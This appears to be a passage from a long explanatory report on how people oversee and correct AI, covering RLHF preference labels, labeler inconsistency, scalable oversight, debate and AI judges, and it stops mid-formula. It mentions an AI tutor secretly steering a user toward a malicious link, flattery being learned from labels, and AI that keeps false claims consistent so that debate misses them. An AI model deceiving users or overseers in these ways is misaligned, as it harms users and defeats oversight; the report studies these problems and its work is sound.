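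As trust falls, the doctor goes back to their own judgment and begins to overrule the machine. The doctor now biopsies some patients the machine classed as healthy, and sees that it was often right about them. Trust recovers, the doctor follows the machine again, and the false alarms start to add up. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough, a doctor with the better machine never becomes certain that it is better and keeps overruling it from time to time. In this example, that happens if fewer than about 23% of patients have cancer.

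The opposite mistake is possible when the disease is common. A doctor with the worse machine then sees many cancers that it caught and none that it missed, and may become permanently convinced that it is the better machine. With these numbers, this could happen if more than about 44% of patients had cancer.

This doctor has no fixed preference and would have learned the truth from complete results, but an observer might easily mistake the overrides for stubbornness or a dislike of machines. The theory includes no data on real doctors, so it can't show how often this happens. But many overseers work under similar conditions, including bail judges and, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out, child-protection hotline workers.

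People may not learn even from complete results. The drug company's managers saw every product's sales and still tended to repeat their largest mistakes. Missing outcomes are therefore only one reason why bad habits persist.

### Traits, learning and the task

Readiness to correct seems to be partly a trait, because attitudes people reported beforehand predicted it. The best evidence that the quality of corrections also depends on the person comes from studies that measure people on one set of cases and test them on another. The bail judges' results were fairly stable by this test. Calibration, or how closely people's average confidence matches their accuracy, may also explain some of the difference. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more from AI help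 than equally able people without them. Those who knew their ability was low gained the most.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a similar pattern among 227 radiologists. Unlike the bookkeeping study, this one compared each judgment with the average opinion of five experts, and it measured calibration on a separate set of patients from the one used to assess the judgments. AI raised the radiologists' accuracy by an average of 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. The estimate was smaller with another common measure of calibration and could have been due to chance, so the pattern isn't firm. It may help explain why skill alone didn't predict which radiologists would benefit.

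Calibration may matter, but people can learn it. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants match their confidence to their accuracy. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's, and their final answers were more accurate than the AI's. Their first answers were already slightly better than the AI's, so better use of its advice was probably only part of the reason. But experience with AI can make calibration worse. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites a study in which working with an AI pulled people's confidence toward the AI's average confidence, which made the overconfident majority even less well calibrated.

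People can learn from an AI's errors only if they notice them. According to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), earlier research found that people check an automated aid more after seeing it make a mistake. Beck and colleagues tested a similar idea by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how workers handled the next seven. Workers who missed the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious.

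Telling reviewers how accurate an AI is may not change much by itself. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 participants judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants moved furthest toward the AI when it contradicted a belief they had held firmly, whether or not the researchers had told them how often the AI was right.

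The task also limits how well anyone can correct. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers did not help. For one table, from the phone maker BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. About 79% of the workers rejected the figure. Selecting reviewers who distrust AI would probably have made that result worse, and a majority vote would have turned a correct figure into an error.

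## What do the preference labels used in RLHF record?

In the cases so far, a mistaken correction usually spoiled one output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid labelers compare a chatbot's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer, so their choices affect the answers it gives to everyone afterwards. A label records which answer someone chose. That choice may reflect the quality of the answers, the labeler's taste, or hardly any opinion at all. There is good evidence that all three happen, but it isn't yet clear how much of a typical dataset each accounts for.

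### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF usually has three stages, according to a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a chatbot to imitate good answers people have written. Labelers then see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer uses these choices to train a reward model that predicts how much people will like an answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's flaws.

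The survey takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't show which of these qualities the person was rewarding.

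To turn choices into rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

The formula used to train a reward model predicts how often people will choose answer A over answer B from the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, the prediction is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices, but the best-known method for this, direct preference optimization, uses the same formula.

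The formula has no term for who made the choice. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all labelers share the same preferences, so when two of them disagree, it treats the disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. A simple way to relax this assumption is to add terms for labeler i:

log odds of choosing A over B = βᵢ × [q(A) − q(B)] + wᵢ × [length of A − length of B]

Quality, q, is what the labelers agree on. Reliability, βᵢ, is how closely labeler i's choices follow q, and is zero for a labeler who ignores it. The taste term, wᵢ, is positive for a labeler who likes long answers and negative for one who likes short ones. A developer could add similar terms for a confident tone or flattery.

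βᵢ corresponds to the response to error in the earlier model of corrections, and wᵢ is one source of that model's item reactions. Nothing here corresponds to strictness, because a strict labeler thinks less of both answers, and this cancels out when they choose between them. Asking for comparisons instead of scores therefore removes the effect of strictness but leaves differences in taste.

Researchers often add only the reliability term, which can be misleading. If most labelers like long answers, the model will count length as part of quality. A labeler who consistently prefers short answers will then get a β near zero, or even below zero, and look careless or deliberately wrong. Liu and colleagues describe richer models in which reliability varies by topic, or each labeler has a separate reward function based on what the developer knows about them.

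### Two labelers, one reward

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben label the same number of pairs. Both think a correct answer is worth two points more than a wrong one. Ana adds two points for a long answer, and Ben subtracts two.

| First answer against second | Ana picks first | Ben picks first | Together | Reward gap that fits the pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against wrong, same length | 88% | 88% | 88% | 2.0 |
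| Long against short, both correct | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| Correct and long against wrong and short | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Correct and short against wrong and long | 50% | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |

The pooled reward gives length no weight, even though length matters to both Ana and Ben. If Ana provided 80% of the labels instead, the pooled reward for length would be about one point, which is half of what Ana would give and opposite in sign to Ben's.

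They both think correctness is worth two points, but because they disagree about length, their pooled choices between answers of different lengths make it look worth only about one. A reward model trained on many such pairs would give correctness less weight than either of them does.

If the developer knew who made each choice, it could estimate Ana's and Ben's tastes separately and recover the two points for correctness. Without that information, the 50% in the second row could equally come from two people who don't care about length or from two people who are guessing.

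### Wrong, different or undecided

The meaning of a disagreement between labelers depends on what they were asked. When an answer can be checked, a label can be wrong. Someone who preferred "Jacob Zuma" because it was short would have let a habit keep them from correcting an error. A label can also be wrong when labelers confirm or change one that an AI has suggested, as the workers who checked emissions figures did. Answers that can be checked in principle, but not by the labeler, are a harder problem.

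On questions of taste or value, a stable difference between labelers may be a legitimate preference. Ben isn't making a mistake by liking short answers. A stable leaning like his would count as a correction habit in a bookkeeper, but here the developer is trying to learn it, at least if the chatbot is going to serve people like Ben.

People also give answers when they have no settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when researchers asked people the same political questions again, their answers on several issues had little connection to their earlier ones. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people form a view on the spot, and it depends on the wording of the question. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

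Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a labeler who considers some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. They argue that the usual check, comparing labels with an expert's, works poorly for preferences because careful people can disagree. If a pair of answers divides people 60 to 40, a careful labeler and a careful expert, each drawn at random from those people, will agree 52% of the time. A labeler who chooses at random will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so it would take thousands of such pairs to tell the two labelers apart. Liu and colleagues propose comparing labelers with themselves instead.

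They also cite research that puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20%. That figure is hard to interpret because calling a label noisy implies that there was a correct label.

### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't reflect real preferences, and that developers should find out which ones do before deciding how to combine them. They tested consistency on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, because in most RLHF datasets the same person doesn't judge the same thing twice. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets contain ratings on a scale of about 100 points, not choices between pairs.

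The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. However, they report that 56% of pairs were inconsistent for the median person in PRISM.

The 56% is probably too high. A much broader comparison in the paper's appendix finds a similar rate, with 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent, but it seems to match only the prompts. PRISM's participants rated several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these differences may just mean that they liked one answer better than another. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical answers.

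The strictest test required the same person, prompt, answer and model. It left 44 inconsistent pairs, with ratings 15 to 90 points apart and 35 points apart on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged what had gone wrong in each pair:

| Explanation | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply to "Hello" |
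| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

These cases show that some ratings reflect almost no real preference. But they were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how common such ratings are. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistent pairs about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they thought nobody could have a real preference about them. But a rater might reasonably have given a greeting a lower score on one occasion if it appeared next to a friendlier one.

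#### The same request in different words

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar prompts to test whether wording affected people's ratings. They considered three pairs equivalent and expected people to rate one prompt in each of the other four as more harmful.

For the equivalent pairs, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two prompts that both asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. For the other four pairs, 8% of ratings went clearly in the wrong direction. In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, about 13%, presumably two people, gave inconsistent ratings to prompts that differed only in wording.

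A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the labelers may not have agreed. On average they gave the first reactor prompt 80 and the second 65. The first asks for steps to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and many people may have thought that was worse. The two prompts about the education of Goldman Sachs executives had the same average, and only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. For two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were about a point apart, but 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. That looks like real instability, since the differences went both ways.

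### Whom does filtering remove?

The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent labelers changes the majority's verdict of harmful or not harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. If so, what a chatbot treats as harmful could depend heavily on which labelers the developer keeps, but the claim is weaker than it sounds.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the labelers and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half as much, or about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five people. When Ghafouri and colleagues drew these panels only from the more consistent half, 17 prompts got a different verdict than with panels drawn from everyone, compared with 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts produce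 18.6%. Verdicts on prompts with ratings near the cutoff of 50 can easily flip when the panel changes, so it would help to know how many flip when researchers remove half of the labelers at random.

There is a deeper problem with how this part of the study measures inconsistency. It doesn't use repeated ratings. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person:

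inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme ÷ expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A low ratio means that a labeler rates prompts on the same theme alike. But those prompts can differ in how harmful they are, and a careful labeler should notice. Suppose five prompts about violence range from mild to appalling, and five others are harmless. A labeler who gives every violent prompt 100 and every harmless one 0 has a ratio of 0 on the violent theme. A labeler who gives the violent prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the harmless ones 0, has a ratio of about 0.7, so the labeler who makes finer distinctions counts as less consistent. That labeler's average rating is also lower, at 30 instead of 50.

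Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where people with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). They interpret this as a bias toward permissive judgments among inconsistent labelers. That may be right, but the example shows that the pattern could also come from how they measured inconsistency. A developer who filtered labelers by this ratio might keep those who call everything on a theme harmful and lose those who distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

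The ratio also doesn't seem to be much of a personal trait. In a model that accounted for demographic, political and psychological characteristics, lasting differences between people made up about 11% of the remaining variance, while differences between themes made up about half. Almost none of the measured characteristics helped to predict the ratio. If inconsistency depends mostly on the topic, rewriting the instructions for difficult topics may work better than removing people.

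Consistent labels aren't necessarily valid, as the simulated AI ratings that favored long answers showed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of labelers who understand "helpful" differently. If one always takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while judging different qualities. Inconsistent labels can still be useful. A person who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference, which can be reasonable to train on.

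The study is good evidence that individual ratings can be unstable, but weaker evidence that this instability biases the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### What if many labelers are under strain?

The occasion noise from labelers' passing moods and fatigue should mostly cancel out over many labels, but working conditions that affect many labelers in the same direction would create a shared bias.

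Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress affects which answers labelers prefer. They suspect that distressed people prefer answers offering immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that chatbots trained on their labels learn to answer this way, especially when a user is upset.

Their calculation shows how a small bias could grow. Suppose labelers are under strain when they make 20% of the choices, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more validating answer. Overall, the share of choices for that answer rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. If it would otherwise have been 50%, the reward gap grows from zero to 0.12. The odds of the trained chatbot giving this answer instead of the other are then multiplied by:

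e^(change in reward gap ÷ strength of the penalty)

If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. The formula describes a perfectly trained chatbot, and real training falls short of that, but it applies to any bias in the labels, including an ordinary taste for long answers. A habit that would be barely visible in a log of individual choices may be obvious in the finished chatbot.

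Labelers who share an employer and a schedule also provide less evidence than the same number of independent labelers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, provide only about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the bias harder to estimate but doesn't change its size.

These figures are illustrative. The paper didn't measure labelers' stress or its effect on their choices. Evidence that such work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where people see violent and abusive material, and much less from people who compare chatbots' answers. The most direct prediction is that labelers will choose validating answers more often as they see more distressing content. Testing it would require AI companies' private records.

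The paper also describes a planned pilot study that would compare three versions of one open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. The study can't show whether stressed labelers cause that style, partly because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3. For now, labelers' strain is a plausible source of bias that companies could look for, but it isn't an established explanation for how a particular chatbot behaves.

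### Does it help to know who the labeler was?

If knowing who made a label helps to predict it, the label depends on more than the answers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran an early test of this kind on three datasets of language questions. They trained the model BERT with and without a code identifying the worker who wrote each question. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on one dataset and from 82.9% to 84.5% on another. On the third, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could have been chance.

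BERT's accuracy on the first dataset fell by up to 23 points on questions from workers it hadn't seen in training. But these workers wrote the questions and didn't judge answers, so BERT was learning their writing habits. The study is a warning about relying on a few prolific workers, but only indirect evidence about preference labels.

Later research has had mixed results on whether knowing who gave a rating helps predict it. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding either demographic information or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, but adding a code for each person raised the average error slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. An earlier system tested on the same data had an error of 0.81 with demographic information and 0.61 when it was also given the codes. So even with the same labels, how useful a rater's identity appears can depend on the system making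 the predictions.

Knowing someone's demographic group is probably a poor substitute for knowing the individual. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) finds that demographic characteristics have less influence on people's labels, and cites similar research in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more. Similarly, in the experiment with emissions figures, workers' attitudes to AI predicted how often they rejected its suggestions.

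Knowing who the labeler is can improve predictions because labelers differ in strictness, taste, knowledge and carelessness, among other things. A developer can't tell from the improvement alone whether to remove these differences or keep them.

#### Removing strictness

Differences in raters' strictness are the easiest to justify removing, because a summary's quality shouldn't depend on who scored it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tried this in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, using scores that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, on four seven-point scales, including accuracy and coherence. Agreement between two raters scoring the same summary was poor to moderate, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50.

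The researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, like the one for hate speech ratings, but also let each rater use the scale differently. Some raters were consistently lenient and others severe. Rater 10 was severe and also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. In the raw scores, the best AI model was one trained without human feedback. After adjustment for these differences between raters, two models trained with RLHF scored higher than that model and the summaries written by people. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored one of those two models.

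If the new ranking is right, a developer who relied on the raw scores could have picked the wrong model. But the ranking is uncertain, partly because many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, because they couldn't estimate one model for all the sources together. Quality estimates from separate models may not be on the same scale, so comparing them could itself change the ranking. They call their results a proof of concept.

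Using AI models as raters wouldn't avoid the problem. In the hate speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol, language models differed from people in severity, in how they used the rating scale, and in how sensitive they were to the group a comment targeted.

### The pluralist reply

Some researchers object to removing differences between labelers. They argue that if people really disagree about what is harmful or helpful, an average hides the disagreement and may represent nobody, as with Ana and Ben. They would rather model each person's preferences, or at least record how opinions differ.

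*PluriHarms* (2026) makes this case with the same dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used to question whether such ratings are preferences at all. It found that people's ratings depended on both the prompt and the person, and that models adapted to individuals predicted those ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. The data cover only labelers in the United States, who rated English prompts rather than a chatbot's answers.

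Better predictions show that the differences between people aren't all noise, because random noise can't be predicted. But the differences aren't necessarily values. A personalized model would also predict better if it learned that one person often uses the top of the scale or always reacts to a particular word. To separate these possibilities, researchers could adjust for how each person uses the scale, then see whether personalization still helps when they reword the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly say that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalizing a reward model to them.

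Developers who model individual preferences still have to decide what the chatbot should do. In their RLHF survey, Liu and colleagues ask whether developers should aim for the average preference, the preference of a particular group, each user's own preference, or a compromise that works reasonably well for everyone. More data can make each estimate more precise, but it doesn't determine which one developers should use. Each labeler also usually judges only a small part of the data, which may be too little to estimate individual preferences well.

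The pluralists seem to be right about taste, and about many questions of value where people's views are stable, but their argument is much weaker for facts. A chatbot could reasonably learn to give Ana long answers and Ben short ones, but it shouldn't give them different answers about who is president of South Africa.

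## What follows for overseeing AI that people cannot easily check?

AI now writes long mathematical proofs and large programs, but few people can tell whether such a proof is sound or such a program has a security flaw. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Harder tasks make errors harder to see, but they don't weaken habits such as strictness or a liking for long answers. We should therefore expect habit to account for more of people's corrections as AI takes on harder work, unless overseers get help spotting errors.

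### Weaker responses, the same habits

The worked example from the variance model shows how this could happen. The AI's scores had a mean squared error of 4.0, and the average overseer removed 60% of each error. Suppose that as the tasks get harder, this average response, b̄, falls to 30% and then to zero, and differences between overseers' responses shrink in proportion, while their strictness, reactions to particular items and noise stay the same.

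| Average response (b̄) | Variation in corrections from error tracking | Variation in corrections from habit | Mean squared error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 35% | 3.50 |
| 0.3 | 12% | 51% | 4.55 |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 6.50 |

The rest of the variation comes from noise and from differences in response. Once b̄ drops below about 0.43, review makes the scores worse than the AI's own. A manager could easily miss this, because the typical correction shrinks only from 2.1 points to 1.6, and overseers would keep making corrections even after they had stopped responding to errors altogether.

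Overseers who realize they can't judge the work may accept everything instead, which leaves the mean squared error at 4.0. That does less harm than correcting out of habit, but it gives no protection if the AI gets worse.

### What averaging removes

Habits that differ from person to person partly cancel out when an organization averages several people's corrections. For n independent overseers, the mean squared error is:

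(1 − b̄)² × 4 + [Var(b) × 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 1] ÷ n

At the original response of 0.6, n overseers leave an error of 0.64 + 2.86 ÷ n, which is 3.5 for one overseer and about 1.21 for five. Adding overseers does not reduce the 0.64, because on average they correct only 60% of what is wrong.

A shared bias doesn't cancel either. If every overseer adds one point to every score, perhaps because the AI's answers sound confident, the square of that bias is added to the formula without being divided by n.

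| Average response (b̄) | One overseer | Five overseers | Very many | Very many, with a shared bias of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.50 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 4.55 | 2.48 | 1.96 | 2.96 |
| 0 | 6.50 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

In the bottom row, a very large crowd without a shared bias reproduces the AI's scores, because the individual habits cancel out and leave no net correction. With the shared bias, the crowd does worse than no review.

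If people respond only weakly, an organization could compensate by dividing their average correction by their average response, b̄. With no shared bias, bringing the mean squared error down to about 1 would then take eight overseers at a response of 0.6 and about 250 at a response of 0.1. The division also magnifies any shared bias, so dividing by 0.1 would turn a bias of one point into ten.

A bias that adds the same amount to every score is fairly easy to remove, because a few items with known answers will reveal it. A reaction that overseers share to certain items, such as overrating wrong answers that read well, is much harder to remove. The organization would have to know which items cause the reaction, and those are the items its overseers misjudge.

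### What an AI learns from flawed corrections

An AI trained on many people's corrections learns roughly what they would change on average. As long as no one person supplies too many of the corrections, individual habits and noise mostly cancel out, so the AI can become more accurate than any of the people who corrected it. But it also learns any bias they share, because nothing in the corrections distinguishes that bias from the goal.

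In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a version of this with AI in both roles. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves, and called the problem weak-to-strong generalization. The strong models usually did better than their supervisors, though not as well as they would have with correct labels. Later research, cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), found that this supervision works less well when the two models' outputs are similar. That makes sense, since the strong model can't easily learn to avoid a mistake that its supervisor also makes.

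Repeated training can make a small shared bias much worse. Suppose a developer trains an AI on overseers' average corrections, collects new corrections and trains it again. The AI stops changing when the overseers are satisfied on average. With a shared bias of s points, that happens when b̄e + s = 0, so the scores end up too high by:

s ÷ b̄

The scores stop changing only when they are wrong enough for the overseers' response to error to offset their bias. If every overseer adds one point, the scores end up 1.7 points too high with a response of 0.6, and 10 points too high with a response of 0.1. In the second case, it takes about 22 rounds for the scores to become 9 points too high. With no response, the scores would keep rising by a point every round. Developers do limit how far training can move a model, and they may run other tests, but the overseers would give no warning and would seem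 happier with the AI after every round.

### Could a clever AI work out what people meant?

A more capable AI might infer what its overseers were trying to do and ignore their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't do this from behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias. The person's behavior, π, is the result:

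p(R) = π

The AI observes π and has to find R. But for any R, there is some planner that would produce exactly the same behavior. Suppose a grader takes a point off every long essay:

| What the grader wants | How the grader acts on it |
|---|---|
| Accurate scores | Well, apart from a bias against long essays |
| Exactly the scores given | Perfectly |
| Anything but the scores given | As badly as possible |
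| Nothing in particular | Gives these scores whatever the goal |

All four explanations predict every score equally well. Watching the grader for longer won't help distinguish them, because the proof assumes that the AI knows what the grader would do in every situation.

The same problem affects the variance model. The strict teacher from the earlier example had a constant tendency of −1 and a response of 0.5, which gives an average correction of −1 + 0.5e, or 0.5(e − 2). If the correct scores are two points lower than the analyst thought, the teacher isn't strict.

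#### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a grader wants by choosing the simplest explanation of the grader's behavior, although scientists usually choose this way when many theories fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains the grader's behavior, adding that the grader wants exactly that behavior makes it only slightly longer. The sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify what counts as accurate and what counts as bias. It is also nearly the same length as an explanation in which the grader wants inaccurate scores and pursues every goal backwards.

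This part of the argument is less firm than the first. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some contrived languages. They give reasons to think it holds in any reasonable language, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A more practical reply is that nobody tries to learn goals without assumptions. Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random error, or they build in a known bias such as short-sightedness. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this, but they argue that such assumptions can't come from the behavior alone. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions, and a developer could try to write them down.

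The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF assumes that people's consistent choices reflect what they want and that variation in their choices is noise. If labelers always prefer the more flattering answer, the formula counts flattery as part of the goal, however much they might regret those choices on reflection. A developer could ask labelers whether they want flattery, but trusting their answers over their choices is also an assumption, even if it is a sensible one.

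The argument is much weaker when the goal is clear. If the job is to find false statements and someone independently knows which ones are false, an analyst can directly measure how closely the overseers' corrections track the errors. When no one can check the statements, the goal may still be clear, but the analyst can't tell from the corrections how well the overseers pursue it.

### Does help from AI improve people's corrections?

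If overseers can't see errors unaided, AI might help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* first measured how much people could add to an AI's accuracy. On 952 questions, ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deception by an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of a few unaided people was right 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases.

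Someone who always knew whom to believe could therefore have scored about 78%. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, scored 69.3%. This was 0.4 points better than the AI alone, which is less than a twentieth of the possible gain and could easily be due to chance. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

The researchers then showed people the AI's two leading answers to the low-confidence questions described earlier. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

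The 61% slightly overstates how gullible people were. When the AI's main answer was wrong, one of the two suggestions was sometimes right, and people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time. So they took a wrong suggestion in about 48% of these cases. They also chose a wrong suggestion in at least 16% of the cases where the main answer was right.

Seeing the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could have been chance. The suggestions mainly led people to agree with the AI when it was right, and did much less to help them correct its errors.

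In another version, the AI divided each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was least sure of. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but it never led to a right answer on the few questions about deception. One of these asked whether an AI tutor was acting suspiciously in a conversation where it was secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The AI dividing the question produced ten questions about gardening. Overseers can't correct an error if the AI leaves it out of what they are asked to check.

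These participants were online workers, not specialists. Experts might have overruled the AI more successfully, particularly on the science questions.

#### More research, more confidence in the wrong answer

Online workers may also have had too little time, or too little reason to try hard. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems in the second of its two experiments. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers gave a first opinion, read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to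 help them check its answer.

The group given the list of suggested research questions was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 75%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help, which may be one reason the list didn't improve accuracy.

Researching the AI's answers made the freelancers more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The same was true of a later group, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and the freelancers may have counted each one they confirmed as support for its conclusion.

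The study doesn't establish how much of the rise came from seeing the AI's answer first, because the questions were hard enough to mislead people without it. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the wider spread may be luck, but it may also be that seeing the AI's answer pulled both weak and strong researchers toward the AI's own score of 75%.

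#### Arguments for both sides

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood. Recchia and colleagues tested a very simple version in their first experiment, in which 192 online workers each answered four questions and could question an AI that was right on three of them. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

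Workers who read the arguments did better than the others when the AI was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could have been chance, and neither group beat the AI's 75%. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis of the AI's errors, but its result is still one of the few signs that a way of presenting AI output can help people detect errors and not just make them agree more. An earlier experiment with weak AI models as judges found the same pattern.

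Workers overcame the AI's errors 72 times. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, workers got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is a good way to catch a confused AI, but it won't catch one that is consistently wrong or one that deliberately keeps its false claims consistent.

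Other studies have found more promising results for debate, but often with an easier test. In those experiments, people who judged debates did better than people who heard from a single AI adviser, but the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than by consulting a leading AI that gave its own answer.

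In a 2022 study, people working with an AI beat both the AI and unaided people. A reanalysis of the data suggests that on factual questions, participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI. Their advantage came at least partly from information the AI lacked, and it will shrink as AI systems gain more information.

### AI overseers share mistakes too

AI overseers are cheap and can read far more than people can. Adding several of them would be a good way to catch errors if each one failed on different items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli measured how much independent information the panel held with this formula:

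effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

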